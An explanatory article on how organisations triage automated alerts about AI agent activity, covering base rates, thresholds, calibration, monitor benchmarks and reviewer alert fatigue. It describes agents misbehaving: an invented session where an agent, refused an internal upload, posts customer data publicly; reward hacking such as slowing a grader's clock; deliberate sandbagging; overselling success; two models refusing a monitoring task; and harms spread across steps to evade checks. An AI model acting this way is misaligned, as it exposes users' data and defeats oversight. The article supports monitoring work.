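# Triage interfaces for people who monitor large volumes of AI agent activity

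## Why people cannot read everything agents do

Triage means sorting cases by urgency when there are more of them than anyone can treat, as hospitals do with patients. Organisations that run many AI agents face a similar problem with the records of what those agents did. A triage interface is the software that determines which records a person sees, in what order and in what form. It is needed because agents produce far more activity than people can read, and only a tiny share of that activity is harmful.

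*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI agent as a system that can plan and act in complex environments with limited human input. It is usually a language model inside a program that gives it tools such as a command line, a web browser or a file editor. The model writes a request to use a tool (a tool call), the program carries it out and returns the result, and the model writes its next request. This repeats until the task ends or a limit stops it. A session is one run on one task, from the first instruction to the last action. Its transcript is the stored record of the instructions, the model's written reasoning where available, and the tool calls with their results.

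Most of a transcript is dull. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) covers almost 18,000 coding sessions that open-source developers agreed to share. The sessions contain 2 million tool calls, or about 110 per session. More than 45% of the calls are shell commands, and most of the rest read, edit or search files.

Now suppose that a user asks an agent to repair a broken monthly report and put the result on the team's internal drive. Well into the (invented) transcript come these steps:

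| Step | Tool call | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 72 | Edit `report.py`: correct the date format | Saved |
| 73 | Run the tests | 14 passed |
| 74 | Run `report.py` for October | Wrote `customers_october.csv`, 8,312 rows |
| 75 | Upload the file to the internal drive | Error: permission denied |
| 76 | Search the web for file-sharing sites that need no account | 10 results |
| 77 | Upload the file to a public file-sharing site | Link returned |
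| 78 | Add the link to the ticket and close it | Saved |
| 79 | Run the tests again | 14 passed |

At step 77 of the invented session, the agent puts customer data on the open internet. Nothing stops it, and the session looks successful because the report works, the tests pass, and the ticket is closed. Something similar nearly happened at the AI company Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), when an upload to an internal drive failed, the company's coding agent tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site, but an automated check stopped it. Kirgis and colleagues make the general point that a correct final result can conceal a harmful earlier step. Somebody or something has to go through the transcript to find that step.

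### How long reading takes

Language models process text in tokens, fragments that average roughly three quarters of an English word. A transcript of 300,000 tokens therefore holds about 225,000 words, which would take about 15 hours to read at an ordinary speed of 250 words a minute. Transcripts of this size are not unusual. Transluce, a research group that builds software for analysing transcripts, describes single transcripts as hundreds of thousands of tokens long.

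Some agent runs are very long. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) examined one run in which an agent had to produce a machine learning paper. The main agent made 554 tool calls and launched helper agents 79 times. The whole run came to almost 13 million tokens, 89% of them from the helpers. At about 20,000 tokens an hour, reading it all would take about 650 hours, or 16 working weeks.

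These figures are rough, because a reviewer can skip a long file listing in a second, while dense code takes far longer to read than prose. Skimming is also risky, because the facts that make a step harmful may lie far away from it. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes evidence as scattered over messages, tool results and intermediate files. One of its examples is a cleanup step that risks deleting saved data the user wanted to keep. That step looks like ordinary tidying to a reviewer who reads nothing else.

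### From record to decision

Because people cannot read everything, organisations need a process for selecting the sessions that people should review. Coverage is the share of agent activity that an organisation records and passes to a monitor, and later steps cannot flag anything outside it. The monitor is an automated system, usually another language model, that reads each transcript and scores how suspicious it is. When the score passes a set threshold, the monitor raises an alert, which is a notice that a person should look at some or all of the session.

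Alerts wait in a queue, and their order determines which ones a reviewer reaches before time runs out. The reviewer usually starts with an overview, a display that summarizes many sessions to help them choose where to look. They then drill down to the underlying steps, which in this example are the upload at step 77 and the refused upload just before it. The reviewer gives a verdict on whether the session was harmful, and someone acts on it by taking down the public link, telling the affected customers and changing what the agent is allowed to do.

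A harmful session can be missed at any of these points, so the share that reviewers catch is the product of the success rates at each one. Suppose the monitor flags 80% of harmful sessions, reviewers open half of the alerts, and they recognise the harm in 90% of the harmful sessions they open. Reviewers would then correctly identify 36% of harmful sessions (0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9).

Anthropic built a chain of this kind for customers whose agents operate a computer by clicking and typing. Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*. A model first summarises each interaction in a few hundred tokens. It then summarises those summaries, typically for one user at a time, and assigns a level of harm, which is used to select reports for human review. If a report seems to indicate a violation, the reviewer opens the interactions it cites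 and a random sample of others. A confirmed violation can lead to a warning or a ban. Sumers and colleagues consider general human review of traffic that no classifier has flagged impractical at this scale, and say it raises privacy concerns.

### Before the action or after the session

All of this happens after the agent has acted. The alternative is an approval prompt, which pauses the program before a tool call until a person allows or refuses it. A refusal at step 77 would have kept the customer data private, which no later review can do.

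A check can prevent harm only if it comes early enough. *StepSafe* (2026), a paper on timely intervention in agents' behaviour, marks three points in a run: the first action that reveals preparation for something unsafe, the first action that is itself unsafe, and the first that does irreversible damage or otherwise causes the harm. In the invented session, the web search at step 76 is the first sign, and the upload is both the unsafe act and the harm, so there is no gap in which to intervene. But if an agent picks up a colleague's administrator password at step 40 and deletes a database with it at step 90, a check that runs during the session has fifty steps in which to prevent the loss.

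Approval prompts have a poor record. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, once per session, replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while the company's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic sells the product that contains this check. The testers also worked in a practice environment with nothing of their own at stake, so people may well be more careful with their own files. Still, actual users approve 97% of prompts. Most of those prompts are probably harmless, but approval fatigue, the habit of clicking yes, likely accounts for part of the figure. Each prompt also shows only one action, often to someone in the middle of other work.

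A reviewer who comes afterwards has the whole record. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CatchBench*, sort the questions an auditor can ask by how much of the run exists. Beforehand there is only the configuration, so the question is whether the agent holds permissions that its task does not need. During the run one can ask whether it is heading for failure. Only the finished transcript allows the auditor to ask which step went wrong and what kind of fault it was. Even then the answer is hard to find: on 126 failed runs, the best automated method they scored put the right step first in 45%. (These were failed tasks rather than harmful acts, but the search is much the same.)

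Review after a session can limit damage that is still spreading, by revoking a stolen password or restoring a backup. It can also prevent repeat cases by changing permissions or banning an account. But it comes too late to prevent the first case of an irreversible harm.

### Three scales at which harm becomes visible

Some harmful actions are recognizable to almost anyone from a single step, such as uploading a customer file to a public site or running a command that wipes a production database. A monitor can catch these with very little context, though it usually needs some. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that in most of the misses its engineers examined, the automated check correctly identified the danger but misjudged what the user had consented to. For instance, it treated a request to clean up a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the project's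 history.

Other harm appears only across a session. *AgentHazard* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate computers, describes their harmful behaviour as often "trajectory dependent". One attack strategy it covers splits a harmful goal into subtasks that each look benign. For example, an agent might read a customer list at step 12, compress it under the name `build.zip` at step 40 and upload `build.zip` at step 90, and each step would pass review on its own.

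The third kind takes many sessions to see. Sumers and colleagues give the example of a user who has an agent click a button on a website. The click could be a test of the site or one of thousands in a scheme to defraud advertisers, and someone reading only that session cannot tell which.

There are even violations that no amount of care with one transcript can reveal. Suppose an assistant serves several companies and states a delivery address. If the address came from another company's data, that is a leak, yet the transcript may read exactly as it would have without one. Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, derives a ceiling for any monitor that sees one transcript at a time:

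balanced accuracy ≤ ½ + ½ TV

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of violations that the monitor blocks and the share of clean sessions that it approves. TV (total variation distance) measures, from 0 to 1, how far the transcripts of violating runs differ from those of clean runs. When TV is 0, no monitor can exceed 50% balanced accuracy, however capable it is. The nine language models that Xu tested scored about 50% on such cases. They averaged 90% when they also had a second run of the same request, with only the other company's data changed, and an explicit rule for comparing the two runs. Xu constructed the cases, and the models are old (GPT-4o was among the strongest), but the ceiling is mathematical and also applies to newer models.

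Alerts about steps, sessions and accounts are different kinds of alert, so an interface that can display only sessions will tend to miss a click farm.

### The quantities that matter

In a hypothetical organisation, agents run one million sessions a month, of which 100 are harmful, and reviewers can properly examine 500. A real organisation could not directly observe the total number of harmful sessions, because it learns only of those that somebody finds.

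The base rate is the share of all sessions that are actually harmful, which here is 0.01%, or one in 10,000. The review budget is the number of sessions people can examine properly in a given period, which here is 500 a month. At 20 minutes per session, that takes about 167 hours, roughly one full-time job. Spending 20 minutes on every session would take about 2,100 full-time reviewers, and reading every session at 15 hours each would take about 94,000.

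Suppose the monitor flags 500 sessions in a month and 40 of them are harmful. Recall, the share of harmful sessions that the monitor flags, is 40 out of 100, or 40%. Precision, the share of flagged sessions that are harmful, is 40 out of 500, or 8%. The false positive rate, the share of harmless sessions that the monitor flags, is 460 out of 999,900, or about 0.05%. Despite this low rate, 92% of the flagged sessions are harmless, because there are about 10,000 harmless sessions for every harmful one.

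A low error rate per action can still affect many sessions. Anthropic reports two per-action rates for its automated check, a false positive rate of 0.4% on 10,000 real tool calls and a recall of 83% on 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted. If each session had 110 tool calls and errors were independent, about 36% of harmless sessions would contain at least one false positive. The real share is probably lower because errors tend to cluster. One company that uses the check found that it blocked at least one action, rightly or wrongly, in about 10% of sessions.

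Without a monitor, reviewers who picked their 500 sessions at random would find an average of 0.05 harmful sessions a month, or one every 20 months. About 2,000 harmful sessions would take place in that time. If the sessions were perfectly ordered, reviewers would find all 100 of each month's harmful sessions in their first 100 reviews.

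## Setting the threshold for an alert

The alert threshold is the suspicion score a session must reach before the monitor raises an alert. Lowering it catches more harmful sessions but also flags more harmless ones. When only one session in 10,000 is harmful, small changes in the false positive rate matter more than large changes in recall.

### Precision at a low base rate

Call the base rate b, recall r and the false positive rate f. Sessions that are both harmful and flagged make up r × b of the total. Harmless sessions make up 1 − b, and the monitor flags a share f of them, which comes to f × (1 − b) of the total. Precision is the harmful part of everything flagged:

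precision = (r × b) ÷ (r × b + f × (1 − b))

This is Bayes' rule, which here gives the probability that a session is harmful given that it triggered an alert. Real alerts outnumber false ones only if recall divided by the false positive rate (r ÷ f) is larger than (1 − b) ÷ b, where b is the base rate. If one session in 10,000 is harmful, recall must be about 10,000 times the false positive rate for half of the alerts to be real.

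The hypothetical month had one million sessions, 100 of them harmful, and reviewers could examine 500. The table shows one monitor at two thresholds. (It is a better monitor than the one in the earlier example, which had 40 harmful sessions among its 500 alerts.)

| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 90% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 1% | 0.01% |
| Harmful sessions flagged | 90 | 60 |
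| Harmless sessions flagged | 9,999 | 100 |
| Total alerts | 10,089 | 160 |
| Precision | 0.9% | 37.5% |
| Harmful sessions among those reviewed | 4.5 | 60 |

At the low threshold, reviewers can open only about one alert in 20. If they choose their 500 at random, they will find about 4.5 harmful sessions. At the high threshold, they can open every alert, find all 60 harmful sessions that were flagged, and have 340 reviews left. Reviewers therefore find about 13 times as many harmful sessions at the high threshold, even though it fails to flag 40 harmful sessions and the low threshold fails to flag only 10.

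*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) analyzes this problem for software that searches computer logs for break-ins. In its example, a small site produces a million log records and suffers two intrusions a day. Each intrusion leaves traces in about ten records, so the base rate is 2 in 100,000. A detector that catches every intrusion and has a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000 has a precision of 66%. If it catches only 70% of intrusions, precision falls to 58%. But if the false positive rate rises to 1 in 1,000, precision drops to about 2%, even when the detector catches every intrusion. Axelsson concluded that the false alarm rate is the limiting factor for such a system.

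His figures were assumptions about a plausible site, and he noted that nobody had yet run experiments on how many false alarms a security officer will tolerate. (The next section covers how people react to low precision.) But the arithmetic does not depend on those details. In the lecture slides *Intrusion Detection*, Beznosov (2012) quotes the same work's advice to measure false alarms against the number of intrusions one expects to detect. In the example month, a false positive rate of only 1% means 111 false alarms for every harmful session flagged, compared with fewer than two at the high threshold.

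### Reading down a ranked list

Reviewers can sort alerts by score instead of drawing them at random. Both columns of the table describe the same monitor, so its 160 highest-scoring sessions contain 60 harmful ones, and the next 9,929 contain another 30. Reviewers who start at the top find the first 60 in 160 reviews. Their remaining 340 reviews find about one more if the other 30 are spread evenly, and all 30 at best. With the low threshold, reviewers therefore find between 60 and 90 harmful sessions if they sort the alerts by score, compared with 4.5 if they pick at random.

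Sorting never does worse on average, as long as sessions with higher scores are at least as likely to be harmful as those with lower scores. If there are more alerts than reviews, the top 500 alerts contain, on average, at least as many harmful sessions as a random 500. If there are fewer alerts than reviews, reviewers working down the list cover every alert and then continue to the sessions just below the threshold. Early experiments in AI control, a field that studies how to use AI models safely even if they cannot be trusted, gave a fixed amount of human review to the most suspicious outputs. In one small pilot, *Early Experiments in Human Auditing for AI Control*, the auditors had too little time.

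Sessions with higher scores may not be more likely to be harmful. For example, if a company's security team uses agents to run authorised break-in tests, a monitor without a record of the authorisation will rank those sessions at the top every month, and reviewers will use up their review time on colleagues' legitimate work. Reviewers can detect this problem by sorting their past verdicts by score and checking whether the share of harmful sessions rises towards the top.

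Tied scores are a more common problem. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had its monitors give scores from 0 to 10 and found that they rarely used the values in between. If 2,000 sessions share the top score, reviewers can only pick among them at random. Running a more expensive monitor on the tied sessions might separate them.

A fixed threshold is still necessary when an alert calls for urgent action. If an agent has just obtained an administrator's password, reviewers cannot wait until the end of the week to see how its session ranks against the others. The decision to pause the agent or wake somebody up has to depend on the session's score alone, because most of the sessions it would be ranked against have not happened yet.

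A fixed threshold also helps when the number of harmful sessions changes from week to week. Suppose reviewers always read the top 125 sessions of the week. In a quiet week, they will read many harmless sessions. In a week when one customer runs 300 harmful sessions, the 125th may look as bad as the first, and nobody reads the other 175. A count of sessions above a fixed score would show that the week is unusual and that reviewers should read more sessions. An organisation can easily combine the two methods, using a high fixed threshold for urgent alerts and a ranked list for the rest. It can set the urgent threshold at the level that would have produced as many alerts last month as its staff can answer at short notice. This requires last month's scores, but not knowledge of which sessions were harmful.

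### When a review is worth its cost

The budget itself needs some justification. If p is the probability that a session is harmful, H is the harm that a review would avert and c is the cost of the review, then a review is worthwhile on average when p × H is larger than c. In other words, review when

p > c ÷ H

H is usually smaller than the total damage, because a review after the session cannot undo all of it and reviewers sometimes miss evidence of harm. If a review costs $20 in staff time and averts an average of $4,000 of damage when the session is harmful, the cutoff is 0.5%. (All the money figures here are invented.)

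The 0.5% cutoff should be compared with the precision of the alerts that a lower threshold adds, not with the precision of all the alerts together. The low threshold adds 9,929 alerts to the 160 from the high one, and only 30 of the added alerts, or 0.3%, are for harmful sessions. Reviewing them would cost about $199,000 and avert $120,000 of damage, so the organisation would be better off reviewing only the 160. The precision of all 10,089 alerts is 0.9%, which is above the cutoff only because the average includes those 160.

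The rule requires a probability, and a monitor's score usually isn't one. A score is calibrated if it matches how often harm occurs, so that 30% of sessions scored 0.3 turn out to be harmful. There is no particular reason to expect calibrated scores from a language model that was simply asked for a rating. One monitor prompt in *Hacking or Just Failing?* (Kezendirane, 2026) explicitly asks for "a rating, not a probability".

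A calibrated score is only valid for the mix of sessions it was calibrated on. Suppose that in a test set where half the sessions were harmful, a score of 0.9 correctly meant a 90% chance that a session was harmful. The score raised the odds of harm from 1 to 1 to 9 to 1, so it multiplies the odds by nine. If only one session in 10,000 is harmful, the same score raises the odds to 9 to 9,999, which is a probability of 0.09%, well below the 0.5% cutoff.

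Base rates also differ between groups of users. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, had a language model judge about 8,600 real coding sessions, some from the public SWE-chat collection and some from Transluce's own staff. Severe cases of overselling, where the agent gives a misleading picture of its success, made up 1.8% of the public sessions and 0.1% of Transluce's. A monitor with 80% recall and a false positive rate of 0.1% would have a precision of 94% on the public sessions and 44% on Transluce's.

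A straightforward way to calibrate scores is to group reviewed sessions by score and calculate the share of harmful ones in each group. This is slow when harm is rare. If reviewers have examined 200 sessions in a score band and found one harmful, the best estimate is 0.5%, but the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 0.01% to 2.8%, which is too wide a range to tell whether the band deserves review. Verdicts also exist only for sessions that somebody opened, so estimating the share of harmful sessions below the threshold requires a separate sample.

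### Different thresholds for different harms

Because the cutoff depends on H, the same probability can justify a review for one kind of harm and not for another. With a review cost of $20, the cutoffs might look like this:

| Possible harm | Damage a review would avert | Review when the probability exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Agent deletes a production database | $100,000 | 0.02% |
| Agent merges unreviewed code into the main version | $4,000 | 0.5% |
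| Agent reports a skipped test as passed | $40 | 50% |

The cutoff for the deleted database is only twice the base rate in the example month, so even a faint suspicion of something that serious is worth reviewing. If more sessions exceed their cutoffs than the budget allows, the organisation has to raise the cutoffs. When all reviews take equally long, it should raise them by the same factor.

Severity tiers only work if the monitor reports severity separately from its confidence. On a single scale, a seven out of ten could mean a near-certain minor offence or a possible disaster. Zhang asked the judge for separate answers on whether the behaviour was present, whether that was hard to judge, and whether the case was severe. Severe meant flagrant (blatant and persistent, or with signs of malicious intent) or consequential, such as a destructive action that is hard to reverse. The fuller text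 of *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* rates consequences on the incident scale that software companies already use, from SEV 1 (worst) to SEV 4, and counts SEV 1 and SEV 2 as severe.

The same text describes a check on severe flags in which a second model made the best case it could that the behaviour was absent, then decided whether to overturn the flag. The researchers revised the judge's instructions after reading the disagreements. According to the text, a transcript is also often poor evidence of severity. Without the full codebase, the researchers could not always tell how much a skipped test mattered. The severity tier a monitor assigns is therefore a guess with its own error rate, and a serious harm in the wrong tier may never reach a reviewer.

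### How false alarms add up over steps

Monitors that can interrupt an agent have to judge steps as they happen, so their false alarms add up over a session, as in the earlier estimate for Anthropic's automated check. If the monitor wrongly flags a share a of harmless steps and its errors are independent, a harmless session of n steps gets at least one alert with probability

1 − (1 − a)ⁿ

If the monitor flags 0.1% of harmless steps, a harmless session of 200 steps has an 18% chance of containing an alert. If every session in the example month were that long, about 181,000 harmless sessions would contain one. To lower that chance to 0.01%, the monitor could flag at most about one harmless step in two million.

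Since errors tend to cluster, 18% is probably an overestimate. If all the errors fell in sessions where every step was flagged, only 0.1% of harmless sessions would be affected. The true figure must lie between 0.1% and 20%, and an organisation has to measure it on its own traffic. Merging the alerts from one session into a single notice reduces the number of notices, but not the number of harmless sessions that somebody has to check.

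Longer sessions are also more likely to trigger false alerts. If each step has an independent 0.1% chance of a false alert, a harmless session of 20 steps has a 2% chance of triggering at least one, and a harmless session of 1,000 steps has a 63% chance. A monitor that scores a session by its most suspicious step will therefore tend to rank long sessions higher just because they are long. Comparing each session with harmless ones of similar length would help.

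Setting the threshold on whole sessions rather than on steps keeps false alarms from accumulating over many steps. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) does this for monitors that look for hacking. It divides a session into chunks, adjusts each chunk's score for who wrote the chunk, and uses the highest score for the session. It then chooses the threshold by the share of harmless sessions that would exceed it.

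*ConfGuard* (2026) shows how much the choice of calibration method can matter, though it studied agents that plan the maintenance of industrial machines, a setting far from office work. It aimed to escalate no more than 5% of the time windows in clean cases. A threshold calibrated on individual windows escalated an average of 9.8% for machines that ran until they failed. Calibrating on whole runs brought the averages to between 2.1% and 3.4%, as long as the machines used for calibration resembled those the monitor was later used on.

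Coarse scores can also cause problems with this procedure. At the 1% setting in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, one monitor flagged only 23 of 3,846 harmless sessions, although the limit allowed 38. Its scores were whole numbers, and lowering the threshold by one would have flagged a large group of tied sessions. *PrefixGuard* (2026), which tries to predict during a run that an agent will fail its task, had a worse version of the problem. Its threshold was meant to allow false alarms in up to 10% of successful runs, but in 25 of 48 trials the monitor raised no alerts. So many successful runs had reached the highest risk level that alerting at that level would have exceeded the limit, so the threshold had to be set above it, where no run could trigger an alert.

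### What current monitors achieve

The example month needs a false positive rate of around 0.01%. Most published results are for rates between 1% and 5%.

An early baseline comes from MALT, a collection of 10,919 transcripts of agents working on software and research tasks, which METR published in October 2025. It covers two kinds of misbehaviour, reward hacking (getting a good score by cheating, for example by altering the program that grades the work) and sandbagging (deliberately performing below one's ability). METR tested its monitors on the 2,690 transcripts that human reviewers had checked, 1,014 of which were harmless. Each monitor was a language model that read a transcript in chunks, with the first five messages repeated in each, and gave a score and a reason.

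At a false positive rate of 5%, the best monitors caught 87% of the reward hacking and 78% of the sandbagging. METR chose 5% because its researchers could check about that many false alarms during an evaluation. That rate is reasonable on a small scale. If 50 of 1,000 test runs involve cheating, a monitor that catches 87% of the cheating raises about 91 alerts, and nearly half are real. In the example month, the same monitor would raise about 50,000 alerts, of which 87 would be real. Checking 500 of those alerts at random would find fewer than one real case on average.

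METR also reports the area under the curve (AUROC), a common measure of how well a monitor ranks sessions. It is the probability that a random harmful session scores higher than a random harmless one. The best monitors reached 0.96 for reward hacking and 0.91 for sandbagging. A monitor with an AUROC of 0.96 could still rank 4% of harmless sessions above every harmful one. In the example month, reviewers starting from the highest score would then have to review 40,000 harmless sessions before they reached the first harmful one.

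MALT contains only 103 cases of natural reward hacking, in which nobody told the agents to cheat. METR found them through unusual scores, keyword searches and some automated classification, so cases that are hard to spot are probably underrepresented. The sandbagging results rest on synthetic cases. Researchers instructed a model to sabotage its tasks, then had another model remove mentions of those instructions from its written reasoning. They found no severe sandbagging that arose naturally, and they warn that real cases might be much subtler. The monitors could also miss blatant cheating. One gave a score of 0 to an agent that had slowed its grader's clock by a factor of 1,000 to make its code look faster.

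In *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, Hall and Thompson (2026) repeated these tests in October 2026 with two of the original monitors and three newer ones, including GPT-6 Astra, keeping the original prompt as far as possible. They also added a dataset of risky things that agents had done for real users. At a false positive rate of 5%, the strongest monitors caught nearly all of the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging. The sandbagging cases were again synthetic, so there is still no good evidence on how well monitors detect natural sandbagging. Two other models, Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5, refused to do the task, which matters to anyone considering them as monitors.

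OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, a news item that appears to cover the same study, gives a ratio of 3,000 false alarms to 2,000 real catches. With 98% recall and a 5% false positive rate, that ratio corresponds to a base rate of about one in 30. At a base rate of one in 10,000, the same monitor would produce about 510 false alarms for each real catch.

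Hall and Thompson conclude that the monitors they tested are not suitable when it is very important to catch nearly every case, but are extremely useful for estimating how common a behaviour is. These estimates are reliable only if the behaviour is not too rare. An analyst estimates the base rate by taking the share of sessions that the monitor flags, subtracting the false positive rate, and dividing the result by the difference between recall and the false positive rate. If the analyst believes the false positive rate is 5.0% when it is really 5.1%, an estimate near 3% hardly changes, but a true base rate of 0.01% would be estimated at about 0.12%, nearly 12 times too high.

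### Mistaking failure for cheating

Many false alarms may come from agents that did a bad job but didn't cheat. In a November 2026 study, Kezendirane built an artificial task to test whether monitors can tell bad work from cheating. The agent had to match customer orders with delivery records and could see a score showing the share of its orders marked complete. It could cheat by dropping unfinished orders from the list or by marking orders complete without evidence. An honest agent that got the quantities wrong could get the same inflated score. To label the runs, Kezendirane's software replayed every action and checked whether undoing the manipulation would have lowered the score.

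A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, performed the task 60 times without any prompting to cheat. It attempted one of the known cheats in 14 runs, failed honestly in 35 and succeeded honestly in nine. (The other two runs did not count.) Several monitors then judged the same runs, at a fixed threshold of 0.5:

| Monitor | Cheating caught | Honest failures flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, prompt defining cheating by its effect on the score | 4 of 14 | 0 of 35 |
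| Llama 8B, prompt listing the two known cheats | 13 of 14 | 20 of 35 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, effect prompt | 9 of 14 | 1 of 35 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, list prompt | 6 of 14 | 1 of 35 |
| Two fixed rules, no language model | 14 of 14 | 1 of 35 |

Changing the Llama monitor's prompt had much the same effect as moving its threshold. The monitor either caught more cheating and flagged more honest failures, or did less of both. Switching to the more capable Gemini model improved this trade-off. The simple rules did best, but only because Kezendirane wrote them for exactly these two cheats.

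One false alarm in 35 honest failures is an encouraging result, but that rate is still far too high for the example month. If 200,000 of the million sessions were honest failures, a monitor that flagged one in 35 of them would raise about 5,700 false alarms from failures alone. The sample is also so small that the true rate could be anywhere between 1% and 15%.

Lowering the threshold does not help with cheating that a monitor does not identify as cheating. Kezendirane scripted runs with a new cheat, in which the agent raised its completion rate by adding and completing orders that were not part of the task. Gemini flagged none of 25 such runs. It usually described the extra work correctly but classed the run as merely incomplete. In an earlier batch of five, it never gave a score above 0.10, so the scores did not stand out from those of ordinary runs. With one combination of prompt and evidence,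 the Llama monitor flagged all 25 cheating runs and none of 25 similar honest runs, but every explanation it gave described something that had not happened. A reviewer who checked such an explanation against the transcript might well dismiss a correct alert.

### Measuring a very low false positive rate

Test sets usually contain much more harm than real traffic, which inflates measured precision. In *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026), between 39.4% and 57.9% of the alarms from common safety monitors concerned safe runs, so precision was roughly 42% to 61%. A monitor with a false positive rate of 1% could not reach that precision at a base rate of one in 10,000. In *ScopeJudge* (2026), which tests monitors for agents that carry out authorised hacking, 7.7% of tool calls were violations. *ScopeJudge* kept violations at their natural rate to make its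 precision figures realistic, but its tasks tempted the agents to break the rules. Precision from either paper needs recalculating with the base rate where the monitor will run.

Recall and the false positive rate carry over better, though very low false positive rates are hard to establish. If a monitor flags none of n harmless sessions, one can conclude with 95% confidence only that its false positive rate is below about 3 ÷ n. For the 1,014 checked harmless transcripts in MALT, that limit would be 0.3%, or 3,000 false alarms a month in the example. To show that the rate is below 0.01%, an organisation would need the monitor to flag none of about 30,000 sessions known to be harmless.

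## What repeated false alarms do to reviewers

People who receive many alerts that need no action tend to respond to later ones more slowly or less thoroughly. Security teams call this alert fatigue, and hospitals call it alarm fatigue. The threshold calculations did not include this effect, because they were based on the assumption that reviewers examine the 500th alert as carefully as the first. A false alert takes 20 minutes of somebody's time and also makes the next real alert easier to miss.

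Suppose a monitor raises an alert whenever an agent uploads a file that may contain customer data. A new reviewer opens the first alert at once, reads the steps around the upload and finds that the file went to the company's own drive. After 50 alerts like that, she leaves new ones until the afternoon because none has been urgent. Then she stops reading the surrounding steps and checks only where the file went. Next she sets up a filter that hides alerts from the team that causes most of them. Eventually she closes the remaining alerts without reading them and misses one about an upload to a public site.

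People may not go through these stages in order, but all of them have occurred in hospitals. *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* classed 61% of intensive care nurses' responses to alarms as ineffective, meaning that the nurses silenced the alarm, responded late, ignored it or switched it off without looking for the cause. After the nurses used an alarm management manual, the figure was still 53%. In a case the American press reported in 2010, a patient's monitor sounded several low heart rate alarms before a cardiac arrest, and nobody working on the unit remembered hearing them.

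### Responding to alerts and trusting silence

False alarms can affect compliance, which is how readily people act when an alert sounds, and reliance, which is how readily they leave things alone when there is no alert. Meyer suggested this distinction in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001), after an experiment with students in a simulated production plant, and developed it in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004). For someone who reviews agent sessions, compliance means opening alerts and reading them properly, and reliance means not opening sessions that the monitor passed.

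In theory, compliance should depend on precision, and reliance on the share of unflagged sessions that are harmless. False alarms should therefore reduce compliance but not reliance. At the high threshold in the example month, 40 of the 999,840 unflagged sessions are harmful, or about one in 25,000. A reviewer can safely leave any one unflagged session alone, although together they contain 40% of the harmful sessions.

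Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this with 32 students. Each student used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while watching a deliberately hard-to-read gauge, and pressed a key when the gauge left its safe range. Three of the four groups had an aid that spoke a word when it detected such a failure. Each student did 80 trials of 30 seconds, and half of the trials contained a failure.

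| | No aid | Perfect aid | Aid with false alarms | Aid with misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts that were real | – | 40 of 40 | 40 of 72 | 8 of 8 |
| Failures without an alert | 40 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 32 of 40 |
| Average time to report a failure after a true alert | 0.91 s (no alert) | 0.41 s | 1.69 s | 0.37 s |
| Ability to tell failures from normal readings (d′, higher is better) | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |

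Students whose aid gave false alarms took four times as long to respond to a true alert as those with a perfect aid. They agreed with 93% of the true alerts and 35% of the false ones, so they were not ignoring the aid. Dixon and colleagues think the students were double-checking the gauge. Even so, they detected failures less well than students with no aid. The aid that gave false alarms had a precision of 56%, which is higher than the 37.5% at the high threshold in the example month.

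The false alarms also reduced reliance. This aid never missed a failure, so the students could have ignored the gauge until the aid alerted them. But even before any alert, their joystick control was worse than the unaided group's, which suggests that they kept looking at the gauge. Students with the miss-prone aid watched the gauge more, but responded to the aid's alerts as fast as anyone else.

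One possible reason is that a spoken false alarm is hard to overlook, whereas a miss may pass unnoticed. *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, by Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, describes a 2012 experiment that removed that difference. Sixty students searched blurred images for the digit 3, with a silent red or green cue before each image, and learned after every trial whether they had been right. In two groups, 90% of the green ("no threat") cues were correct. The group whose red cues were 95% correct relied on the green cues. In the group whose red cues were only 75% correct, the green cues had no detectable effect on students' decisions.

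The effect therefore doesn't depend on sound. The size of the effect is less certain, and misses also reduced compliance in some other experiments. Wiczorek and colleagues also cite Gérard and Manzey (2010), who found that a few misses were enough to reduce reliance, while compliance fell only after a larger drop in precision.

Lost reliance could be expensive in a review queue. If a reviewer stops trusting the monitor and spends 100 of her 500 monthly reviews on unflagged sessions that she picks on a hunch, and her hunches are no better than chance, she will find a harmful one about every 20 years. (Sampling unflagged sessions to measure what the monitor misses has a different purpose.)

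### Alarms in intensive care and on the ward

*Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) covers every alarm from 77 intensive care beds in San Francisco over 31 days. The monitors raised 2,558,760 alarms for 461 patients. Most were silent text messages, but 381,560 made a sound. That is 187 per bed per day, or about one every eight minutes.

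Nurse scientists checked 12,671 alarms for six kinds of abnormal heart rhythm and found that 88.8% were false. One patient accounted for 45% of the alarms, so the overall rate may not describe a typical patient. The false alarm rate varied by type, from 32% for ventricular fibrillation, a lethal rhythm, to 97% for one kind of slow heartbeat.

Many correct alarms were useless too. One patient with a persistently irregular heartbeat had an average heart rate of 130 to 135, and the alarm limit was 130. Nobody adjusted the settings, and the monitor raised an average of 211 alarms an hour for six days.

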